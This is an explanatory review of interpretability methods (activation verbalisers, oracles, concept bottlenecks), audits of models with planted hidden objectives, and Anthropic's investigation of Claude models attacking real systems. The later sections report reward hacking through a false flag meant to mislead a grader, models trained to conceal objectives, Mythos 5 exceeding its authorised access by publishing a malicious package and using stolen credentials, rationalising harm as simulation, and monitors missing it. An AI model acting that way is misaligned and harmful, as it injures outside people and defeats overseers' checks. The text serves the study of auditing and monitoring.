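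An NLA's user has to hope that the topic of interest comes up. Activation oracles, which Karvonen, Chua and colleagues presented in *Activation Oracles* (2025), take a question along with the activation. An oracle is a copy of the target model that has been further trained to answer questions about system prompts, perform classification tasks, and predict the text around an activation. The paper reports that oracles could also recover information that was in fine-tuned models but not stated in their context, although the oracles were not trained on activations from fine-tuned models.

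The question makes an oracle convenient, but it also suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian can produce a sensible reply from the question alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings shifted the scores by up to 10 percent. One oracle, asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names. (The team notes that its training recipe was minimal.)

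A correct answer can also mislead. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle could reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. The answer would seem to reveal the model's thinking but would come only from the prompt. The paper offers tests designed to resist this. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies these blind spots, separating what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words.

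*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also used oracles, asking them whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The question was put with the two options in both orders because an oracle may favour the one it read last. In one version the oracle had to answer with one of the two words, which makes the results easy to compare but leaves no way to answer that the model had no belief either way.

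### Tests with known answers

Some later tests use facts that researchers can check. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) worked with models that others had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to an NLA. For most of these models, the NLA's text revealed the word. Anthropic's auditors also had some success with NLAs on a model with a planted objective.

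Denamganaï tested the claim that an NLA can identify a state without describing it correctly. He ran different explanations through the reconstructor and measured which one produced an activation closer to the real one. The verbaliser's own explanation did better than explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Compared with versions of itself that had a single claim altered, such as "copyright" instead of "trademark", it did better only 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With 35 conversations, the uncertainty range is 47 to 73 percent, so the result is compatible with guessing.

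This is what Šekrst and Geld would predict, but the experiment has a flaw that probably exaggerates the failure. Denamganaï had to assume that the verbaliser's explanation was true. Since many such claims are false, he must sometimes have replaced one false claim with another, and in those cases there was no reason to expect a lower reconstruction error from the original. He also tested only one small NLA, and only claims about the conversation. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a light rewording that kept every claim true increased the reconstruction error by 1.78 degrees on average, while a false claim in nearly the same words increased it by only 0.06 degrees. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise judges explanations claim by claim, and compares the usual score with that of a reconstructor that was not trained together with the verbaliser.

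In the broadest test, *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviours of language models and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

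They then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it could also use an NLA, an activation oracle or an SAE. None of the three improved its predictions overall, for either of two target models. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't help either. The tools changed some predictions, improving some and worsening others.

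The NLA's output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour. When an edit changed the behaviour, the output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of cases. The predictor had to infer the connection from their both appearing in the text. The loan officer would also have to infer the connection if an NLA mentioned Ana's postcode and her rejection.

One can object that the researchers did not let the predictor steer the model or change the prompt, which is how the NLA developers recommend following up an explanation. They had to forbid this because the predictor could otherwise have run the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore counts against reading causes directly from the text, but not against using NLAs as a source of ideas.

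Bazzani and Mossing found that NLAs helped in one area. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. For nearly all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model guessed better from NLA explanations of its own activations than from the text. The model seems to hold information that it cannot report when asked, although the verbaliser may have done some of the inference. Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage of NLAs may shrink when a more capable model reads the document.

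In another test, Qwen answered 30 exam questions with a black square marking the right option, then one with the square marking a wrong option. When it got the last question wrong, a judge had to decide from the NLA's explanation whether the square had caused the error. The researchers knew whether it had because they had also run the question without the square. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped much. Scores for naming a plausible method behind a maths answer declined with further training, while the reconstructions kept improving.

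Bazzani and Mossing suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If they are right, even a better verbaliser could not provide that information, and the bank would still have to change Ana's postcode and run the model again to see whether its output changes.

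## Models built to be interpretable

Researchers use probes, sparse autoencoders and NLAs to try to explain models trained only to perform well. Because these explanations are hard to check, some researchers would rather build models that people can understand from the start.

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues for using interpretable models in areas such as criminal justice and healthcare, where a wrong decision can do serious harm. In this debate, a black box is a model that is either secret or too complicated for a person to follow. Rudin thinks that explaining black boxes instead of replacing them is likely to perpetuate bad practices. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that every explanation fails on some inputs, but a model that people can read directly needs no separate explanation.

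On this view, Ana's bank should use something like a scorecard, which adds points for income and subtracts points for debts, and approve anyone who scores more than 600. If Ana lost 80 points for her postcode, the loan officer would see that on the card. Because the scorecard is the model, he would not have to ask whether an explanation of the model was faithful.

Rudin argues that such a simple model need not make more mistakes, contrary to a common assumption. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) also expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It recommends always aiming for an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, and says that most people don't even try.

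Critics reply that the evidence for Rudin's claim comes mainly from tabular data, where each column, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests, already means something. Single pixels have no such meaning, so a scorecard for pixels would be neither readable nor accurate. This limits the claim's scope, but banks and courts make many decisions from tables of this kind.

### Concepts between input and decision

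*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) extends the idea to images. One part of the model turns an image x into scores ĉ for concepts that people have named, and another part predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

x → ĉ → y

Training therefore needs images labelled with both the concepts and the answer. It minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, where λ sets the relative weight of the concept error.

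In one experiment, the model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts that doctors also use, such as narrowing of the joint. In another, it identified 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs using 112 concepts, such as red wings. Koh and colleagues report accuracy competitive with that of ordinary networks. The model's concept scores were also more accurate than those from linear probes trained on an ordinary network.

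The main attraction is that a person can correct the model's concept scores. If a radiologist notices that the model has missed a bone spur, she can change that score and the model will recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with the true concept labels and found that they improved the predictions. Correcting a probe's reading wouldn't change the model's decision, because the decision doesn't depend on the probe.

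A weakness of the bird experiment, however, is that every photograph of a species has the same 112 concept labels, even if the bird's tail is out of view. A network could recognise the species first and then produce the matching list of features. Its concept scores would be highly accurate even though it had not used the concepts to identify the species.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) used heatmaps to check which pixels the concept scores depended on, and found that those pixels had little connection to what the concepts were supposed to mean. Heatmaps have their own problems, and the result also depends on the training. Margeloiu and colleagues set λ to 1 for the knees but 0.01 for the birds, and they admit this choice matters a great deal.

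### What a score of 0.62 can hide

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry information beyond the concept it is named after. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, known as leakage, in 2021.

Suppose one of the concepts in the bank's model is "unreliable income", and the model rejects anyone who scores above 0.60. Ana and another applicant, Ben, have identical work histories. In training, the model learned to give people with that history 0.62 if they came from Ana's postcode and 0.58 if they did not, because this matched the bank's old decisions more closely. It therefore rejects Ana and accepts Ben. The officer's screen rounds both scores to 0.6 and gives unreliable income as the reason for Ana's rejection.

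Correcting the concept would not expose the problem. If the officer sets Ana's score to 0, the model approves her, and if he sets Ben's to 1, the model rejects him. The score does control the decision, but it also reflects the postcode, which its name doesn't mention.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

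where c is the plain yes or no, ĉ is the score, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Both 0.62 and 0.58 round to "yes". If half the applicants with a "yes" score 0.62 and half score 0.58, someone who knows only the "yes" has one bit of uncertainty about the decision, as with a coin toss. The exact score removes it, so the leakage is one bit.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage on artificial data whose concepts had nothing to do with the answer. A model that used the concept scores was still highly accurate, which only leakage could explain. When the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as expected with irrelevant concepts.

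Rounding is the simplest remedy, but it treats a score of 0.51 like one of 0.99, so the model loses information about its uncertainty. It also loses accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete. The same researchers recovered some of the uncertainty by running the concept predictor repeatedly with random units switched off, rounding each result and then averaging them. When they averaged without rounding first, the leakage seemed to return.

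Developers can also train the part that makes the decision on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use small differences between scores. But then it is not trained on the concept predictor's mistakes. Or they can add an unnamed channel for information the concepts miss, but then part of the decision is unexplained.

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make a model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that stored the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helped it predict "male". *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared pairs of models that scored similarly on standard tests but leaked by different amounts.

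A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. The standard bottleneck scored 0.0523 and a design called ECBM scored 0.0017. ECBM's score was low because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

### Language models with few connections

Removing most of a language model's connections can make it more readable without naming concepts in advance. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao et al., 2025) describes models whose training forces most weights to zero, so each component connects to only a few others.

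On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text about equally well. Each circuit could do its task without the rest of the model, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed the circuit and kept everything else.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined the weights one by one and judged a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones interpretable. Dense models did much worse on the same test, so the method does not find a meaning for every weight. The paper's broader claim that a large fraction of all parameters can be explained is less impressive because it counts the weights that are zero.

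Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while large language models have billions. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps called bridges to convert each model's activations into the other's. This could help explain models people already use, but the explanation would describe a substitute model, as attribution graphs do.

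### Two conditions for a faithful explanation

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was built and defines "faithful explanation".

Their first condition, agreement, requires the explanation to predict what an intervention will do. If Δ̂ℓ is the predicted change in a token's logit and Δℓ is the actual change, then

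|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

for some stated tolerance ξ. Suppose an explanation attributes 1.5 points of the logit for "goal" to the concept "sports". If switching the concept off lowers the logit by 1.4 and the tolerance is 0.2, the explanation passes.

The other condition, validity, requires that the model was trained on the kind of change the test makes. The deletion tests for heatmaps often fail this condition. Masking a word is a fairer test for Steerling because it is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in words hidden behind a mask token.

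However, Madsen and colleagues use integrated gradients to calculate the importance of input words, a method that moves in small steps from the mask to the word. The model was trained on masks and words, but not on mixtures of the two, so this method does not fully meet their own condition.

An explanation can also satisfy both conditions and still mislead people. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The explanation may correctly predict what happens when someone changes the concept, but the concept's name leaves out gender. They therefore call a whole model inherently interpretable only if its concepts also take part in the computation, have accurate names, and account for a stated share of each prediction.

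### How Steerling uses its concepts

Guide Labs first had a language model tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the tags into a library of about 33,000 concepts. A smaller model used the library to label the training text. In a small study, people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of a concept. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The ratings support the names as descriptions of text, but the study didn't test what the concepts came to represent inside Steerling.

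A concept layer sits between the transformer's last layer and the output. It splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is the contribution of the named concepts, û is the contribution of about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and ε is the remainder. Since the output step is linear, each token's logit is also the exact sum of the contributions of these three terms.

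The sum is exact because ε is defined as the remainder, so it would be just as exact if the concepts were random directions. The error terms in attribution graphs guarantee a match in the same way. The important measure is how much of the prediction the named concepts explain.

Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer accounted for 87.6 percent of the logits' magnitude, and 89.3 percent after they trained the model to follow instructions. But both figures include the unnamed concepts. For example, if the named concepts contributed 1 point, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the score would be 87.5 percent, although the named concepts contributed only an eighth of the total.

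To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the predicted concept scores with the true labels early in training. By the end of training, the model used only its own scores, so leakage could have developed later. None of the company's four measures of interpretability tests for leakage directly. A related measure of the overlap between the named and unnamed parts worsened from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

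### Accuracy and cost

The best evidence on how much the concept layer reduces performance comes from smaller models that Guide Labs trained in pairs, with and without the layer, using computing power that varied about a thousandfold. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale, and that all four measures of interpretability improve with more computing power. Part of the trend may come from keeping the concept library the same size throughout. This put the small models at a disadvantage, because the layer made up about 89 percent of the smallest model's parameters but only 4 percent of Steerling's.

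The table compares Steerling with open models of similar size, using average benchmark scores in percent.

| Model | Before instruction training (7 tests) | After instruction training (6 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the table does not isolate how interpretability affects scores. Still, after instruction training, Steerling is about 20 points behind the three strongest models, none of which was new in 2026.

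Guide Labs also tested a version without the remainder ε, in which everything had to pass through the concepts. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, dropped from about 0.36 to 0.31, and the company kept the remainder. The trade-off that Rudin disputes therefore partly remains, because Steerling's accuracy depends partly on a channel that nobody can read.

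### Who has checked it

Nearly all the evidence about Steerling, including the tests of steering, comes from Guide Labs. After the main training, steering by adding a concept's direction brought the concept into the text more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did, but the text was worse. Steering got a combined score of 1.02, compared with 1.16 for prompting. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them.

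Madsen and colleagues explain that steering failed their validity condition because the model had never encountered such changes in training. They then trained it to activate the added concept and produce words typical of it, which raised the score to 1.15. This training makes steering more useful, but the higher score is weak evidence about how the model uses its concepts without steering.

Guide Labs promised in its original announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that the model could trace any token to its training data. Madsen and colleagues are more careful in the later paper. They say the system finds training passages that resemble the output, but not that these passages caused it.

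A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training the concepts to match human labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The warning is too strong as stated, because each active concept directly changes the logits. But the concept layer comes after all the transformer's other layers. If Ana's bank used Steerling, those layers could reject her because of her postcode, and the concept layer might then show "consumer debt" because the model was about to write a sentence about debts. The concepts would correctly explain the choice of words but not the rejection. Madsen and colleagues say that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

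*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, tested Steerling and an ordinary language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It used Steerling's built-in control for replacing concept scores, and concluded overall that mechanistic methods could not correct the models' errors despite "near-perfect internal representations". If that holds for Steerling, it counts against the main promise of a concept bottleneck, that people can fix a decision by fixing a concept. However, the study describes all of Steerling's concepts as medical, while Guide Labs puts the medical share at 8 percent, so its concept library may not have suited the task.

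## Audits with and without a known answer

Most language models have no layer of named concepts, so people have to search the finished model for hidden flaws. An alignment audit is a search for unwanted aims or habits, usually before a model's release. If the auditors find nothing, the model may be harmless, or they may have missed something.

A planted objective is a hidden goal that researchers train into a model so they can check auditors' findings against a known answer. Ana's bank could train a copy of its model to reject everyone from one postcode, give it to auditors without telling them about the rule, and see whether they find it.

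### A goal that researchers planted

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. This seems to be the exercise Amodei cited as evidence that interpretability has practical uses. They first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited flaws that appeared only in the documents, so it seems to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

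Four teams looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts meant to elicit the objective from the model, and searches through the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

The winning teams had access to both the model's internals and the documents that had taught the model its objective. An auditor can search those documents for suspicious passages without understanding any of the model's activations, so access to the internals may not explain why these teams won.

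Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage. They used automated auditors, language models that plan and run their own investigations, to look for the root cause of the same model's behaviour. Auditors with an NLA did better than the baselines, and they could succeed even though neither they nor the NLA had seen the data behind the objective.

This is the best evidence so far that NLAs help with audits, but it comes from a single model whose secret has been public since 2025. An auditing agent might recognise the case from memory, just as GPT-5 could describe the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 from memory. The baselines would presumably have the same advantage, so this possibility casts more doubt on the agents' absolute success than on the comparison with the baselines.

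### Fifty-six models with secrets

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test set, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or inventing citations.

They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour in the model. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. In the milder version of this training, the team only showed them answers that revealed nothing, and in the stricter version it also penalised confessions.

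The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each condition, it could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. At the end it named ten possible behaviours, and a run counted as a success if a judge model found the right one among them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool. With ten guesses, the agent may name a common fault like flattery by luck, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates themselves.

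| What the agent could use besides chatting | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Starting the target's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools don't use the target's internal representations. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it hides as an assistant. Another tool has the target write the user's side of the conversation, and the third has it continue an answer that the auditor has begun. A helper model writes many varied prompts for each tool. Without the helper, the tools did no better than ordinary chatting.

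Five tools used activations: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into predictions of the next word. On models that had learned from documents and had only the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The best prompting tool reached 86.6 percent on the same models. On models that had learned from conversations, the activation tools made almost no difference. On models with the stricter training, tools that had helped on easier targets often made the agent worse.

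The comparison is somewhat unfair to the internal tools. The SAEs, the logit lens and the oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations may not have been active in any of them. By contrast, the agent could give the helper model hints about what to try. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that some tools produced good evidence in separate tests but did not help the agent, because it used them too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A human expert or a stronger agent might do better. NLAs were not among the tools, since AuditBench came out three months before the paper on them.

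Even so, on the largest set of models with known answers, asking many varied questions worked much better than looking inside.

### Planted and natural objectives

How an objective was trained into a model strongly affects how easy it is to find. Training on documents exposes a model to explicit statements about its own habit, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability methods could reveal such text. The model from 2025 was also trained on documents, so the NLA result comes from the kind of target that seems to suit internal tools best.

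A natural objective would probably leave no such trail. It might develop gradually because some behaviour kept earning rewards, without any text that named the objective. But planted objectives may be harder to find in one way, because researchers train the models to deny them. Success rates on planted objectives could therefore be too high or too low as estimates for natural ones. A tool that fails on planted objectives is a poor candidate for finding natural ones, but a tool that succeeds may still miss them.

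Also, the worst natural faults may not be objectives. Anthropic's audits of its own models, where nobody knows the answer beforehand, have so far found faulty data, a misleading line of code, and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence.

### Two findings from release audits

The faulty data caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in other languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted which foreign languages the NLA's explanations mentioned. The explanations repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began, and almost never mentioned the others. An NLA with only a general tendency to mention foreign languages would not have produced this pattern.

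The explanations also included a more specific claim, that the model suspected the user's first language was "really" Russian. The counts cannot confirm this, because they would be the same if the model had represented Russian without forming any belief about the user. This hardly mattered for the audit, because someone can correct the faulty training examples without knowing what the model thought about its users.

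The other case is from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set the variable "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. Nothing it wrote explained why. According to the NLA's explanations, the model was thinking about a program that would grade the script and saw the variable as a way to mislead that program.

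Anyone who reads the script can see that the variable is false. The NLA adds only the motive, and there are more innocent explanations. The model might have written the line first, intending to obey, and then used a macro after all. A direct test would be to rerun the task with different information about who will check the script and see whether the false line disappears. The experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers for a reward makes the NLA's account more believable because it shows that a Claude model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but it involved a different model in an artificial setting.

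Such caveats are easily lost in retelling. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes what appears to be the same episode and states that the model "reasoned internally" about how to avoid detection by the grader. That sentence does not indicate that the description of this reasoning came from a tool known to invent details.

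### When Claude hacked real companies

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In these tests, a model has to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional company's machine. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports Anthropic's first explanation, a "misunderstanding" with the outside firm that had set up the tests. Anthropic also said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. Within days, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz countered in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that the important failure was one of alignment, because Claude should have realised it was operating in the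 real world. He suspected that it had rationalised away the evidence. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named motivated reasoning as one of the causes.

The full analysis followed on 9 September in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In its most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 found a document saying that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public repository for such software. The model spent most of the session trying to register an account so that it could publish a malicious package under that name, and at one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside machines installed the package before PyPI removed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's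 live database.

The model repeatedly wrote that all of this was a simulation. How one judges its actions depends heavily on whether it believed that. This question about an internal state has no known answer and has real consequences, so it is a good test of how much internal evidence can contribute.

### Testing the stated belief

Most of the useful evidence came from showing Mythos 5 altered versions of its own transcript. Anthropic first showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgement only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the real internet, but during this task it rarely did, or rarely said so.

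The researchers next edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. But it took actions outside the test environment in about 45 percent of reruns with or without those signs. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 percent of cases.

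A reminder to leave other systems alone stopped the model 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing in the transcript, but only 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model continues because it has already begun.

These experiments make it hard to accept that the model attacked because it honestly mistook its situation for a simulation. If that were the cause, evidence against the simulation should have changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. Anthropic points out that the reruns start in the middle of a long transcript, so some of the bad behaviour may carry over from earlier in the transcript. That supports momentum as an explanation more than it supports an honest mistake.

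### What the activations added

Anthropic used two internal tools, NLAs and the template lens (T-lens). The T-lens measures how closely the model's current activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text. Mythos 5 did not hedge in the sentences where it called its environment simulated, but words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored high at 11.6 percent of the tokens in those sentences, compared with 8.2 percent in similar control sentences.

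The NLA evidence looks stronger at first. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated during 234 of its actions, and for 44 of them (19 percent) the NLA's explanation contained a sign that the environment was real. The researchers excluded cases where the surrounding text already questioned the simulation, because the NLA might have picked up the doubt from that text.

However, the NLA may have been describing the page rather than the model's belief about it. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA's output described a real Stripe page, which it was. The page's contents would have been in the activations whatever the model concluded about them, and an NLA that had learned from ordinary text might describe any such page as real. Interpreting the 19 percent requires knowing how often the NLA describes a page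 as real when a model knows it is using a convincing imitation of the internet.

The team also looked for signs of rationalisation in the model's answers to later questions. Of 2,430 answers that called the environment simulated and the actions harmless, 103 (4 percent) had NLA explanations with a stable signal of rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could be innocent. The NLA may only be describing the text, because the model was writing an argument that would let it continue.

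Another of the incidents, which involved an unreleased research model, provides a control for this. When asked what it would do if its target were certainly real, the model said in 225 answers that it would not attack real targets, but in 210 of them it carried on with the task anyway. The NLA showed a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of those 210 answers and in none of those where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is the right kind of comparison, but the control group may have been very small. If it was the remaining 15 answers, a signal that appears in 10 of 210 cases would be absent from all 15 about half the time by chance. Also, an answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing, so the innocent reading predicts the same difference.

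Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and says only that they "weakly" suggest a gap between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. That assessment seems about right. The case against the honest-mistake explanation would be nearly as strong without these results.

### The verdict on motive

Anthropic concluded that the incidents involved two forms of misalignment. These were biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its next step, and recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even if that could do harm. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew it was being dishonest. It also found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight in any of the incidents.

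The verdict fits some models better than others. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote openly that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional one. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, caused by an early version of Opus 4.6. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to quit before it attacked an outside machine. When questioned, it never said that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated party.

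With the new assessment, Anthropic withdrew its July account. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. Amodei had given much the same warning in 2025.

Anthropic reportedly made a similar claim in a letter to Congress, calling the hacks "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays this from a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who had objected to the company's draft legislation. Calvin adds that Anthropic later walked the claim back. This is a second-hand account from a critic, and it omits the letter's date and the form of the retraction.

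If the quotation is accurate, the September assessment contradicts only part of it. Anthropic still says it found no goals beyond the task. But it no longer considers the misconfiguration a sufficient explanation, because a model that weighed the evidence fairly should have stopped.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Because the access was deliberate, a misconfiguration cannot explain this incident either.

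### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read what the model did and wrote, and judge how obvious the signs of the real internet were. Checking the internal evidence requires the model's activations and an NLA trained for that model. Readers of the transcript have neither, so they cannot recalculate the 19 percent.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has more access. Under an agreement with Anthropic that initially runs for eight weeks, it can read transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. This access should allow METR to judge whether Anthropic chose its examples fairly and ran the experiments as described. Repeating the NLA measurements would also require Anthropic's internal tools, which the company does not list as part of METR's access.

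One reason to give Anthropic's revised account some credit is that it is less flattering than the first. A company trying to make itself look better would have had little reason to change its explanation from a configuration error to misalignment.

The claim that newer models are safer is harder for outsiders to check. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. They may have better judgement or be better at recognizing a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explains the improvement.

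Measuring evaluation awareness with NLAs may not settle this, because comparing two models would require two different NLAs, each with its own rate of false alarms. A higher count for Mythos 5.1 could mean that the model recognises tests more often, or only that its NLA's output is more likely to mention them.

### From full understanding to monitoring

Anthropic's audit before the release of Mythos 5 gave no warning of anything this serious. The company then tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did so reliably. But new monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

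This problem is one reason for a change of direction at the company. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by taking them apart, but now focuses more on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, mainly because it was disappointed with progress on the older goal, whereas Lindsey gives more weight to new needs.

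One need is to watch for misbehaviour that models don't put into words. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write out less of their computation, monitors that read only text will miss more. The other need is to investigate incidents like the hacks, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

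The argument for monitoring is sound, but it establishes only that internal monitors are needed, not that the present ones work. False alarms are a serious obstacle when there are so many transcripts to check. Anthropic went through about 481 million when it searched for further incidents, and an internal monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would have produced about 481,000 false alarms. In the Mythos 5 case, the rationalisation signal appeared in only 4 percent of the answers where the researchers looked for it.

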